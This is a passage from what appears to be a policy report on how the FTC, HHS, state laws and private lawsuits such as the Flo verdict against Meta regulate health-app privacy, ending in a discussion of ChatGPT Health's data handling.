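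This defense is better than any Flo had, because Hims can point to a passage describing much of what it did. Still, the FTC has long held that accurate fine print may not cure a misleading headline, and the homepage's assurance was close to the opposite of the policy. The May 2023 policy also can't by itself justify sharing that started in 2020, so Hims would need to show that earlier versions disclosed as much. The claims based on words like "discreet" look weaker, because a customer could take that to mean plain packaging.

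Hims moved to dismiss the case in October, arguing that its policy disclosed the sharing and that the FTC had misread ROSCA. MedCity News (2026) had earlier quoted the company as calling the claims baseless and saying the FTC ignored evidence from a nearly three-year investigation. On November 10 the FTC (2026) announced that five more states had joined the suit. Rijo (2026), in *Hims & Hers faces seven states*, reports that this raised the counts from nine to sixteen, with all seven new ones under state law. Judge Vince Chhabria had set a hearing on the motion for January 7, 2027, but an amended complaint normally replaces the earlier one, so Hims may have to file its motion again. The FTC still lists the case as pending.

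### How long the FTC took

The table shows the time until the FTC announced a settlement or filed suit, measured both from the first alleged sharing and from the first prominent public report of it. Where only the starting year is known, the time is counted from July 1.

| Company | First sharing alleged | Public exposure | FTC action | Years from first sharing | Years from exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
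| Flo Health | 2016 | February 2019 | January 2021 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| GoodRx | 2017 | February 2020 | February 2023 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| BetterHelp | 2017 | February 2020 | March 2023 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Premom | 2018 | August 2020 | May 2023 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Monument | 2020 | December 2022 | April 2024 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Cerebral | October 2019 | December 2022 | April 2024 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Hims & Hers | March 2020 | December 2022 | July 2026 | 6.3 | 3.6 |

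The median is about five years from first sharing and a little under three from exposure. The exposure date for Hims comes from the investigation by The Markup and STAT, which named it among 25 telehealth sites that used trackers to notify technology companies when a visitor added a treatment to the cart or checked out. The reporters could see the trackers but not the customer lists, which became public only after the FTC used its power to demand documents in October 2023.

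In every case, journalists or a nonprofit publicized the conduct before the FTC acted. This suggests that finding such cases depends heavily on outsiders, who can detect only the kinds of data sharing visible from a browser or a phone. FTC investigations are confidential, however, so the agency may have learned of the conduct some other way.

Some of the delay is less troubling than it looks. An agency needs time to collect documents and negotiate, and the figures here measure the time until the result, not until the FTC opened its investigation. Public exposure also sometimes stopped the conduct long before any order did. Flo stopped sharing data with Facebook almost at once. But by the FTC's dates, Hims kept sharing data for at least 17 months after the press report and seven months after the agency demanded documents.

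In another respect the figures are too favorable, because they include only companies that the FTC eventually acted against. If a company's sharing came to light in 2020 and the FTC never pursued it, the company has no end date and is left out of the table, although its delay is longer than any shown. The typical wait across all companies that did something similar must therefore be longer than these medians, and the FTC may never bring a case against most of them.

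### Seven cases and 350,000 apps

The FTC's 2024 notice cited a 2021 news report that IQVIA, a health data company, had counted more than 350,000 digital health apps on the market. Seven cases amount to about one for every 50,000 apps.

The ratio shows that the FTC can't be checking health apps one by one, but it doesn't measure how many violations went unpunished. The app count includes apps that few people use, apps that HIPAA covers and apps that share nothing with advertisers. It is also a worldwide snapshot from one year, while the cases span five and a half years. A broader definition of a health case would add a few to the case count, such as the 2023 settlement with Vitagene, a genetic testing company that had left customers' reports unsecured online. The case count also leaves out investigations that the FTC closed without a case.

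Counting apps also understates how many people the cases affected. Flo alone had more than 100 million users when the FTC acted, and the FTC said 55 million people had visited or used GoodRx since 2017. If a few popular apps account for most use, as is typical of app stores, a handful of well-chosen cases can cover a fair share of users. The cases may also deter companies the FTC never contacts. A lawyer advising a telehealth startup in 2024 could point to the BetterHelp order and its $7.8 million payment. But Hims was allegedly still sharing data more than a year after the GoodRx and BetterHelp settlements, so the deterrent was not reliable even for a large company with its own legal staff.

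The Markup and STAT's tests of 50 telehealth companies' sites give a smaller but more informative denominator. Of these sites, 25 were reporting carts or checkouts to technology firms, and 13 had trackers that collected answers to medical intake questions. By December 2026 the FTC had acted against three of the companies tested: Monument, Cerebral and Hims. That is 6% of the sites, or at most 12% of the 25. The reporters chose the sites, so the sample doesn't represent health apps as a whole, and some of the 25 may have had proper consent. Still, the tests are much better evidence than the 350,000 figure that the practice was common among companies like these and that most of them faced no federal case over it.

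## What the FTC can and cannot do as the default enforcer

The FTC became the *default enforcer* for health apps, meaning the agency that acts under general law when no sectoral regulator can. A limit on its powers can therefore leave a harm without a responsible regulator.

### Broad reach and flexible orders

The FTC's main advantage is that it can often act on a new product without new legislation. Congress banned unfair or deceptive practices in 1938, and in 2021 the FTC applied that ban to a period tracker.

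The FTC can also get information that outsiders can't. Its civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, can require testimony, written answers and documents such as Hims's customer lists. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer questions for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law, as it did with several chatbot makers in 2025.

FTC orders can require a company to delete data and the models built from it, as well as to stop a practice. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, settled claims that it had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. It had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms it had built from data that its Kurbo diet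 app collected from children without their parents' consent.

Deleting the data alone would have let these companies keep much of what they gained from it, because a model retains patterns from its training data after the data is gone. Removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult, so the simplest remedy is to delete the whole model. A small company can usually train another face recognition model, but deleting a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) could cost its developer far more than any penalty a health app has paid. The FTC has mostly obtained deletion orders through settlements, so courts have had few chances to decide how far the agency's power to require deletion extends.

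The health app orders were weaker on this point. Flo had to tell the firms that received its users' data to destroy it, but the order put no duty on Facebook and did not cover anything that Facebook's advertising systems had already learned from the data.

### Firms that promise little and firms the law exempts

In all seven health cases, the FTC alleged that the company had broken a promise. Deception is hard to prove when a company has said nothing reassuring, so companies have a reason to remove reassurances from their sites, although they may lose customers if they do.

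The FTC can bring an unfairness claim regardless of what a company has said. Its case against Kochava, a data broker that sold the locations of mobile phones, tested this power because Kochava had no dealings with most of the phones' owners and had promised them nothing. The FTC sued in August 2022, alleging that buyers could use the data to trace people to abortion clinics, places of worship and domestic violence shelters. In May 2023 a judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not adequately alleged that the sales were likely to cause substantial injury, the first part of the unfairness test. The FTC filed a more detailed complaint, which the judge allowed to proceed in February 2024.

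The FTC can sometimes act against a firm that made no promises, but it needs more evidence of harm, and its case against Kochava took about 18 months to get past the first challenge. Whether such firms fall into a scope gap depends on how much injury courts require the FTC to show.

The exemptions in the FTC Act are clearer. The FTC's overview of its powers (2025) lists banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and common carriers as exempt. Common carriers are businesses, such as phone companies, that must serve the public on equal terms. All of these firms have their own regulators, so the exemptions don't usually create gaps. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the common carrier exemption covers only carrier services, so the FTC would have authority over a health app sold by a phone company.

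The exemption for nonprofits is more of a problem. The FTC Act covers only organizations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, which excludes genuine charities. In January 2022 Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit that counsels people in distress by text message, had shared data from its conversations with a for-profit company it had created, which used the data to develop customer service software. The charity had removed identifying details before sharing the data, and it ended the arrangement within days of the report. HIPAA probably didn't apply, since the service doesn't bill insurers, and the FTC could not have brought a Section 5 case against the charity, whatever it had promised.

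The Health Breach Notification Rule narrows this gap in the FTC's scope. It applies regardless of the FTC Act's usual limits on jurisdiction, so a nonprofit whose app counts as a personal health record must notify users of a breach.

### Why a first violation usually carries no penalty

A company that violates Section 5 for the first time generally pays no fine. The FTC can get an order telling it to stop, and the company becomes liable for civil penalties if it breaks that order. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019, for example, was for violating a 2012 order. In a passage reproduced in IAPP's *Guide to FTC Privacy Enforcement* (2017), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog wrote that companies in most FTC privacy cases paid nothing. The money available depends on which law the company broke:

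| What the company did | Civil penalty | Refunds to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Violated Section 5 for the first time | No | Only after a separate administrative case |
| Broke an FTC order that names it | Yes | Possible |
| Broke the Health Breach Notification Rule, ROSCA or an FTC trade regulation rule | Yes, if it knew or should have known | Yes |
| Did something the FTC had already condemned in a litigated administrative case against another firm | Yes, if it actually knew this | Only after a separate administrative case |

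The argument for sparing first offenders is weak when a company has broken its own explicit promise. It is reasonable in other cases, because "unfair" and "deceptive" are broad words and a company may not know that a practice is illegal until the FTC tells it so.

Until 2021 the FTC could get refunds by going straight to federal court. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which Congress added in 1973, lets the agency seek an injunction there. From the late 1970s the FTC persuaded courts to order refunds in the same cases, and this became its usual approach. In fiscal 2019 it filed 49 complaints in federal court, compared with 21 in its own administrative process, and won $723.2 million in refunds and surrendered profits.

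In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's use of Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to obtain refunds for consumers. The case concerned Scott Tucker, whose companies made payday loans online. A customer who borrowed $300 would expect to repay $390, but the fine print renewed the loan automatically, and the total could reach $975. A district court ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion, and the justices unanimously reversed. They reasoned that an injunction, which Section 13(b) authorizes, prevents future harm and does not pay for past harm. They also noted that Congress passed Section 19 of the act two years later, allowing refunds under certain conditions, and was unlikely to have written those conditions if the FTC could already get the money without meeting them.

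Section 19 still gives the FTC a route to refunds for a first violation of Section 5, but the route is long:

1. The FTC files a complaint in its own administrative process. An administrative law judge hears the case, the commissioners can review the decision, and the company can then appeal to a federal court.
2. Once the order is final, the FTC sues in a district court. It must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.
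3. The court can order refunds, but it cannot add punitive damages.

The FTC generally has to bring a case within three years of the conduct. In the health cases it typically acted about five years after the alleged sharing began, so some of the conduct would usually have fallen outside that limit.

If the company has also broken a specific rule or statute such as ROSCA, the FTC can skip the administrative case and ask a court for refunds directly. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to settle the FTC's claims under ROSCA that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent.

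The health cases follow the same pattern. Flo settled under Section 5 alone, three months before *AMG Capital*, and paid nothing. In every later case except BetterHelp's, the FTC also invoked a law that carries penalties. BetterHelp agreed to refunds that the FTC could otherwise have won only through an administrative case followed by a lawsuit.

Refunds would be a poor remedy for privacy violations by many health apps. BetterHelp's customers had paid for therapy, so there was money to return, but people who lose some privacy by using a free app have usually paid nothing.

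The lack of first-offense penalties is a powers gap, even though Congress attached the conditions to Section 19 on purpose. It did so in 1975 and could not have had apps that share medical data in mind. After *AMG Capital*, the House passed a bill to restore refunds under Section 13(b), but it never became law. For apps that the breach rule covers, the rule's penalties now close most of the gap if the FTC uses them, which it didn't do against Hims.

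### Orders that bind one firm, and slow rules

An FTC order binds the company it names. In early 2023, GoodRx and BetterHelp accepted bans on sharing health data for advertising. Hims could have treated those orders as a warning, but it would not have violated either one by continuing to share such data.

The FTC has one way to extend a decision to other companies. If it has condemned a practice in a litigated administrative case, it can seek civil penalties from any other firm that knows the practice was condemned and engages in it anyway. The FTC usually proves knowledge by having sent the firm a copy or summary of the decision. In September 2023 it sent such notices to five tax preparation companies, warning them against using customers' confidential information for unrelated purposes such as advertising. The notices relied on older cases. There is no public sign that the FTC sent similar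 notices to health apps, though the warning would apply quite well to them.

The first six health companies all settled. The FTC got a fairly quick result each time, but the settlements gave it no new basis for penalizing the next company. A win against Hims wouldn't provide one either, because that case is in federal court, though it would give other judges a ruling to follow.

FTC rules apply to every company the agency regulates, but it has trouble writing them. Since 1975 it has had to follow more steps than most agencies when it makes rules on unfair or deceptive practices. It must publish an advance notice, have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, and offer informal hearings with limited rights of cross-examination. The FTC began work in 2019 on a rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel and finished it in October 2024. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck the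 rule down because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives. The FTC also began a broader project on commercial surveillance and data security in August 2022, but it had not proposed a rule when its leadership changed in January 2025.

When Congress authorizes a specific rule, the FTC can normally use the ordinary, faster rulemaking procedure. For example, it proposed amendments to the Health Breach Notification Rule in May 2023 and adopted them in April 2024. The slow procedure and the limited reach of its orders are gaps in the FTC's powers, and Congress could close them one subject at a time without expanding the agency's jurisdiction.

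### Seventy-one people for privacy

The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists 71 full-time posts for privacy and identity protection, out of 583 for consumer protection and 1,183 in the whole agency. Staff in those posts handle identity theft, credit reporting and data security as well as health apps, though staff elsewhere in the agency also bring cases that involve privacy.

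Congress gave the FTC $383.6 million for fiscal 2026, about 10% less than the year before. According to *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, that funding came with 1,100 posts, while the agency had the equivalent of 1,224 full-time staff in fiscal 2025. The agency's investigation of Hims took almost three years, so its small privacy staff can pursue only a few such cases at once.

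The FTC keeps its authority and legal tools even when it is short of staff. Since 2021, when it began bringing health app cases, the effect of the shortage has looked more like weak enforcement than a true attention gap. But with so few people, the agency may give no attention to harms its leaders rank low. In its budget document, the FTC says it needs the money to "effectively pursue President Trump's agenda," and the priorities it describes include children's safety online, censorship by technology companies and deceptive subscriptions. The document's highlights for fiscal 2025 include no case about adults' health data.

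### How the Rytr order came and went

Section 5 is so general that much depends on how the current commissioners read it. Rytr sells an AI writing tool that had a feature for drafting customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that some subscribers had used the feature to produce hundreds or thousands of reviews containing specific details they had never supplied. It charged Rytr with unfairness and with giving others the means to deceive consumers. Rytr settled, and that December the commission approved an order banning it from offering any service for generating reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented.

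A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the commission withdrew the order on its own initiative and with Rytr's consent. The law firm Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found only one or two similar reversals in the past two decades. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commission found that the original complaint had not alleged that anyone published a fake review, that Rytr knew of any deception by its users, or that consumers were likely to suffer substantial injury. It added that the tool had legitimate uses, such as writing a first draft for the user to edit. As a policy reason, it cited the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation."

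The legal criticism is fairly strong, and Ferguson had made much of the same criticism before Donald Trump returned to office, so the reversal is weak evidence that the White House dictated the result. It is better evidence that companies and consumers can place little reliance on an FTC order. The commission could reopen the Flo and BetterHelp orders in the same way, because it issued them. Federal courts issued the GoodRx, Premom, Monument and Cerebral orders, so a judge would have to change those.

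Skadden concludes that the FTC has largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do but still brings them over false claims about AI. For example, it brought a case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing found 53%. If Ferguson's reading of Section 5 is right, harm done by a tool's users is often outside the FTC's scope, but if the 2024 majority was right, the FTC has authority over more of that harm and is largely not using it.

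### Control by the president

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter. The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and Trump cited none of these. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional and that the president can remove commissioners at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction.

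Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the officials who exercise it. Voters then know whom to blame when an agency fails. Roberts also doubted that independent agencies escape politics, since an agency shielded from the president tends to defer more to Congress.

Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that Congress created the FTC on the understanding that it would be independent. Fixed terms and seats for both parties were meant to stop a president from using the agency to punish enemies or help allies, and those protections mean little if a president can fire every member of the other party. She added that presidents already had considerable influence because they name the chair and shape the budget, and that the FTC's priorities had always shifted between administrations.

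Roberts's point about blame has some force for a default enforcer, since the president is now plainly answerable for the FTC. But a president answers for the whole government, and very few people will choose a candidate based on health app privacy. The FTC's history doesn't strongly favor independence either. The agency left the breach rule unused for thirteen years while its commissioners were fully protected from removal, and it sued Hims when they had no such protection in practice.

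The larger loss may be the minority commissioners. In the Flo case, Slaughter and Rohit Chopra took a minority view of the breach rule that became the commission's policy within the year. Ferguson's dissent in Rytr also went on to become the commission's position. As of December 2026 the FTC has two commissioners, both Republicans. Godoy (2026), in *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*, reports that Trump has nominated a third, Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection bureau. The law still caps each party at three of the five seats, but a president can leave the other two empty.

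The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), expects policy to swing more between administrations and the White House to have more direct influence over consumer protection. There is already some sign of this in a policy statement on AI that the FTC issued within days of the ruling, which Branch describes in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The statement closely follows the administration's AI agenda, and in it the FTC asserts that Section 5 could override some state AI laws, although the FTC Act does not expressly say so. If courts accepted that view, an FTC decision not to act on an AI harm could also make it harder for states to act.

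Political direction of the FTC produces attention gaps, because the agency keeps its authority and tools whoever is in charge. Congress can limit these gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners, or more than a simple majority, before an agency acts. A supermajority rule could give the minority party a veto over a president's use of the agency. It would also make cases easier to block, a serious drawback for an agency whose most common failure with health apps was to do nothing.

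## How HHS, the states and private lawsuits tried to cover health apps

Others besides the FTC tried to protect health data that HIPAA does not cover. HHS tried to extend HIPAA to more kinds of data, several states passed health privacy laws that bind companies outside HIPAA, and users of the Flo app won a jury verdict against Meta under a 1967 wiretapping law.

### HHS and the trackers on hospital websites

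In June 2022 The Markup reported that 33 of 100 leading American hospitals had Facebook's tracking pixel on their websites, and the pixel could send Facebook data showing that someone was booking an appointment. HHS clearly had authority over the hospitals, but it was less clear whether that data counted as protected health information.

In a bulletin on December 1, 2022, HHS said that trackers inside a patient portal, which people reach by logging in, generally have access to protected health information. A hospital that uses them needs either each patient's authorization, or both a purpose that HIPAA permits and a contract that makes the tracking company a business associate. HHS went further on pages that anyone can read without logging in, taking the position that HIPAA could apply whenever a tracker connected a visitor's IP address with a visit to a page about a particular condition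 or provider.

The American Hospital Association's *OCR reminder* (2022) presented the HHS bulletin to members as a reminder of existing rules. A year later the association sued over it, together with a Texas hospital association and a regional health system. In March 2024, days before its brief was due, HHS softened the bulletin so that it protected the IP address and page visit only if the visit concerned the person's own health. Under this version, HIPAA covered a visit to a hospital's cancer page by someone seeking a second opinion about a brain tumor, but not a visit to the same page by a student researching a term paper. A hospital can't tell the two apart, so it would have to treat both as patients.

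In *American Hospital Association v. Becerra* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas vacated, or canceled, this part of the bulletin. HHS had argued that the court couldn't review the bulletin because it had no legal force. Judge Mark Pittman rejected this argument because the bulletin told hospitals what HHS would treat as a violation, so they had to follow it or risk penalties.

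Pittman then turned to HIPAA's definition of identifiable health information and found that the combination of IP address and page visit failed both parts of it:

- **Relating to health.** A person who opens a page for booking dialysis could be a patient, a relative, a researcher or a hospital employee. HHS called it common sense that some visitors are looking into their own conditions. Pittman was willing to accept that most are, but noted that Congress had used the words "reasonable basis" only for identifying the person.
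- **Identifying the person.** Knowing that someone looked up a condition supports a guess that they have it. Pittman held that a guess does not amount to identifying a person and their condition.

The court's argument about whether the data relates to health is fairly strong, because HHS had made the data's legal status depend on a motive that nobody records. Its argument about whether the data identifies anyone is weaker. The court called the data inherently de-identified, yet HHS's privacy rule lists IP addresses among the identifiers that a hospital normally must remove before calling data de-identified. The ruling also fits poorly with how advertising works, because an advertiser will pay for a list on which most people have kidney disease even if some are only relatives of patients.

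HHS appealed in August 2024 and dropped the appeal ten days later, according to Healthcare Dive (2024). The rest of the bulletin stands, including its treatment of patient portals and of forms where people type in symptoms. The bulletin is stricter than Section 5 in one important respect, because HHS does not accept a privacy policy or a cookie banner as permission to share protected information. Hims, by contrast, is relying on its privacy policy to defend itself against the FTC.

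Guidance let HHS respond within six months of the press report and probably changed some behavior. In April 2024 Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital and insurance group, began notifying 13.4 million people that trackers on its websites and apps may have sent their information to Google, Microsoft and X. But guidance can only interpret an agency's existing statute. The FTC's 2021 policy statement similarly stretched the breach rule, but no company challenged it in court. A formal HHS rule would probably have failed too, since Pittman found that the statute itself unambiguously excluded the data.

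Even the original bulletin would have done little about most health apps, because HHS could argue about which data HIPAA covers but could not change which companies Congress made subject to it.

### State laws that follow the data

Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in April 2023. The Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion ten months earlier, and supporters of the bill feared that other states could use data from period trackers and phone locations to prosecute people who traveled to Washington for care.

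The act protects *consumer health data*, which is personal information that someone could reasonably link to a consumer and that identifies the person's past, present or future physical or mental health. The definition includes diagnoses, vital signs, precise locations that could show a person seeking health services, and conclusions that a company draws from other data, such as a pregnancy inferred from shopping. Under the state attorney general's guidance, a record of someone buying toilet paper is ordinarily not health data, but information that an app collects to track digestion is.

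Almost any organization that does business in the state and decides how to use such data must comply. The act sets no minimum size and has no general exemption for charities, so it covers nonprofits that Section 5 does not. It does not cover government agencies or data that HIPAA already protects.

Washington's law requires a company to get a person's consent before collecting health data beyond what is necessary to provide the service the person asked for, and separate consent before sharing it. To sell the data, the company needs a signed authorization that names the buyer and expires after a year. Agreeing to general terms of use does not count as consent, so a company could not defend itself, as Hims has, by saying that users accepted its terms. No federal agency is clearly responsible for a marketing company that resells a list of people with high blood pressure, but under Washington's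 law the company would need a signed authorization from every Washington resident on the list.

The attorney general can enforce the act, and individuals can enforce it by suing under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Individuals have to show an injury to their "business or property," which is difficult for someone who has lost privacy but no money. The FTC has similar trouble showing substantial injury in unfairness cases.

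The first suit under the act came in February 2025, almost a year after its main duties took effect. Cassaundra Maxwell accused Amazon of collecting location data through advertising code in other companies' apps, including OfferUp, a marketplace for used goods. Her claim depends on treating ordinary location data as health data because it could reveal visits to a clinic. She is also suing the advertising company that received the data, which the FTC has not tried in any of its seven health cases.

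Nevada passed a similar law in 2023 but gave individuals no right to sue, and Connecticut added health data to its general privacy law. Virginia's 2025 law covers only reproductive and sexual health information, but individuals can sue under it. New York's legislature passed a broader bill in January 2025. It would have made companies wait 24 hours after a person opened an account before asking permission for nonessential uses of health data. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December, saying its breadth would leave companies unsure what information it covered.

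Companies also object that the state laws differ. Nevada's law covers information only if the company uses it to identify someone's health status, while Washington's has no such condition. If a pharmacy uses its record of a customer's pregnancy test purchase only to manage stock, that record could be health data in Washington but not in Nevada. Tracking these differences costs money, and small firms have fewer lawyers to do it. The research described earlier on fragmented federal oversight also found inconsistency costly.

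The state laws differ more often than they conflict. A company that follows Washington's consent rules will usually satisfy Nevada's too, so it can use one policy nationwide if that policy meets the strictest state's requirements.

Defenders of the state laws reply that the states acted because Congress did not. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor, partly because California's leaders objected that it would override their state's stronger protections. A single national law of similar strength would probably be better for both companies and users than fifty separate state laws, but overriding the state laws without passing a national one would reopen the scope gap for the people they cover. Federal plans to override state AI laws raise the same issue.

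### The jury verdict against Meta

Users of Flo's period tracker sued the company in early 2021, soon after the FTC announced a settlement with Flo. They also sued Facebook (now Meta), Google and the analytics firm Flurry, all of which had received their data. Google and Flurry settled before trial, and Flo settled during it. On August 1, 2025, a jury unanimously found Meta liable.

The verdict rests on Section 632 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, the 1967 wiretapping law. It bans using an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of everyone involved. The users argued that filling in Flo's opening survey was a conversation with the app. When a woman tapped an answer such as "I'm pregnant" and moved on, Facebook's code inside the app recorded her choice.

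Meta asked Judge James Donato to overturn the verdict. Donato refused, in *Frasco v. Flo Health* (2025), a ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and rejected Meta's main arguments:

- Meta said it had received only a secondhand report from Flo. A computer scientist had testified that Facebook's code captured the answers as the app was processing them.
- Meta said that software is not a "device." Donato answered that the legislature had not tied the law to any particular technology, and that the user's phone was a device in any case.
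- Meta said it had not acted intentionally, because Flo chose what to send and Meta's terms prohibited health data. Donato pointed to evidence that Meta had written the code, encouraged developers to use it and profited from what it collected.

The users also sued Flo under California's medical confidentiality law. During the trial Donato said this claim faced "an insurmountable problem," because the evidence did not fit the statute's definitions of patient, provider or medical information. Flo settled before a ruling. A general eavesdropping law had covered a health app's data, but the medical confidentiality law, which like HIPAA had narrow definitions, probably would not have. California expanded the medical law in 2023 to cover reproductive health apps, too late for the data in this case, from 2016 to 2019.

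The wiretapping law has a different limit. Donato relied on the fact that Facebook's code recorded the answers in real time. BetterHelp and Hims sent customer lists from their own files, often well after the customers had signed up, which looks much more like the secondhand repetition that Section 632 does not cover.

The statute provides $5,000 per violation even without financial loss, and Donato read it as leaving judges no discretion to award less. The users' lawyers estimated that as many as 1.6 million people could claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). At one violation each, the total would be $8 billion if everyone claimed and $800 million if a tenth did. At a hearing on September 30, 2025, Donato signaled support for the users' plan for paying claims but did not rule. Meta was preparing an appeal, according to Grande's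 *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* (2025). Meta may have a reasonable argument about the total, because a federal appeals court held in 2022 that combined awards under a statute of this kind can be unconstitutionally large in extreme cases.

The settlements with the other companies total $59.5 million, with $48 million from Google, $8 million from Flo and $3.5 million from Flurry (Levine, 2026, *Flo Period Tracker Settlement Update May 2026*). Flo had not paid the FTC anything. In October 2026, Donato said he would give final approval but cut the lawyers' request for $19 million in fees (Law360, *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*).

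### Protection, speed and deterrence

| | HHS bulletin | Washington's act | Suit over Flo's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | People using the websites and apps of firms that HIPAA covers | Washington residents, and others whose data a company collects there | Flo users from 2016 to 2019; only Californians share in the verdict against Meta |
| How long it took | Under 6 months from press report to bulletin | 10 months from the abortion ruling to passage, then 11 until its main duties began | 6.4 years from press report to verdict |
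| What a company risks | HIPAA penalties, except for the part the court vacated | State penalties and private damages | $5,000 per violation in California |

The suit over Flo's data was by far the slowest of the three, but it probably deters companies the most. Even a tenth of the possible award would be about 100 times what BetterHelp paid. The verdict is also against Meta, whose code runs in very many apps, so one change there can affect more users than an order against any single app maker. Meta began limiting the data that health advertisers could send it in January 2025, before the verdict but while this and similar suits were pending.

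The HIPAA Journal counts hundreds of class actions over tracking tools on websites and health apps, including suits over the hospital trackers that HHS can only partly regulate since the Texas ruling. When HHS dropped its appeal, the law firm Morrison Foerster predicted in *HHS Withdraws Appeal of Federal Court Decision Regarding Online Tracking Guidance* that these suits would continue. In November 2026 a California federal judge certified four classes of Facebook users who accuse Meta of collecting their health information from providers' websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*.

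Deterrence works best when companies can tell what is illegal, and here they often can't. Cybersecurity Law Report's *CIPA Jury Verdict Against Meta* describes conflicting pretrial decisions under the California wiretapping law in 2025. Cautious companies may remove harmless tools, while others keep using theirs and hope for a favorable judge.

Private suits also concentrate on cases with large potential awards, because lawyers who are paid from the award look for large groups of users and statutes that set a fixed sum per violation. An app that leaks the data of 5,000 people in a state without such a statute meets neither condition, and courts don't look for violations themselves. Washington's attorney general is responsible for finding such apps when they affect people in Washington, and has the authority and tools to do so. In a state with no comparable law, that work falls largely to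 the FTC, which has 71 privacy staff.

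## Who is responsible for health and companion chatbots

A health chatbot can harm someone in two ways. If a woman asks about a lump in her breast, the company might use or share her question in ways she didn't expect, which is a privacy harm. The chatbot might also tell her not to worry, and she might see a doctor months too late. The FTC handles most privacy harms outside HIPAA, while the FDA is the obvious candidate to handle bad medical advice from software. The same chatbot can have a regulator responsible for only one of these harms.

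### Following a medical record into ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for a small group of users in January 2026 and opened it to adults across the United States on July 23. Users can connect their hospital records and Apple Health data, which ChatGPT uses to answer their questions. The first version kept health conversations in a separate space. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside that space, so the July version can draw on the records in any conversation.

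Suppose a patient has a cholesterol test at a hospital and then connects the hospital's records to ChatGPT.

1. The hospital holds the result, and HIPAA applies in full.
2. The patient signs in to the hospital's website through ChatGPT and requests the records. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 discourages hospitals and their software suppliers from obstructing such requests.
3. Another company fetches the records. In the January version this was b.well Connected Health, which, according to JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI*, runs a network that lets consumers pull data from hospitals, insurers and laboratories. In this role b.well acts for the patient and OpenAI, not for the hospital, so it is probably not a business associate.
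4. OpenAI stores a copy. It is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, so HIPAA does not apply.
5. The patient asks about the result, and ChatGPT repeats it in its answer. The conversation is now a further copy. If the patient disconnects the hospital, OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days, but the conversation stays until the patient deletes it.

OpenAI agrees that HIPAA doesn't apply to ChatGPT Health. On its help page *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the company calls the product a "personal wellness" service and declines to sign business associate agreements for it. It does sign them for ChatGPT for Healthcare, which it sells to hospitals and insurers. HIPAA therefore applies when a doctor asks about the cholesterol result through the hospital's account, but not when the patient asks ChatGPT Health about the same result.

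Several other laws bind OpenAI. Section 5 requires it to keep its promises. The Health Breach Notification Rule very likely applies, because the product draws on several sources and manages the records for the patient. OpenAI also acknowledges in its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) that some of the information may be consumer health data under Washington and Nevada law. So Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, overstated the point when she told The Record in January that OpenAI is "only bound by its own disclosures and promises."

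In most states, though, the company still writes most of the rules, as Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, said in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). HIPAA sets out which disclosures a hospital may make, but OpenAI wrote its own list, which allows it to disclose data when it decides, in its "sole discretion," that someone has violated its terms.

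### A privacy promise that lasted four months

OpenAI's safeguards are better than those of most apps the FTC has pursued. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before each use of connected records, though users can choose to always allow it. OpenAI says that it does not sell the data or use synced records to target ads, and that it encrypts those records more heavily than ordinary chats. If ChatGPT is about to send health information to another connected service, extra checks compare the action with what the user asked for.

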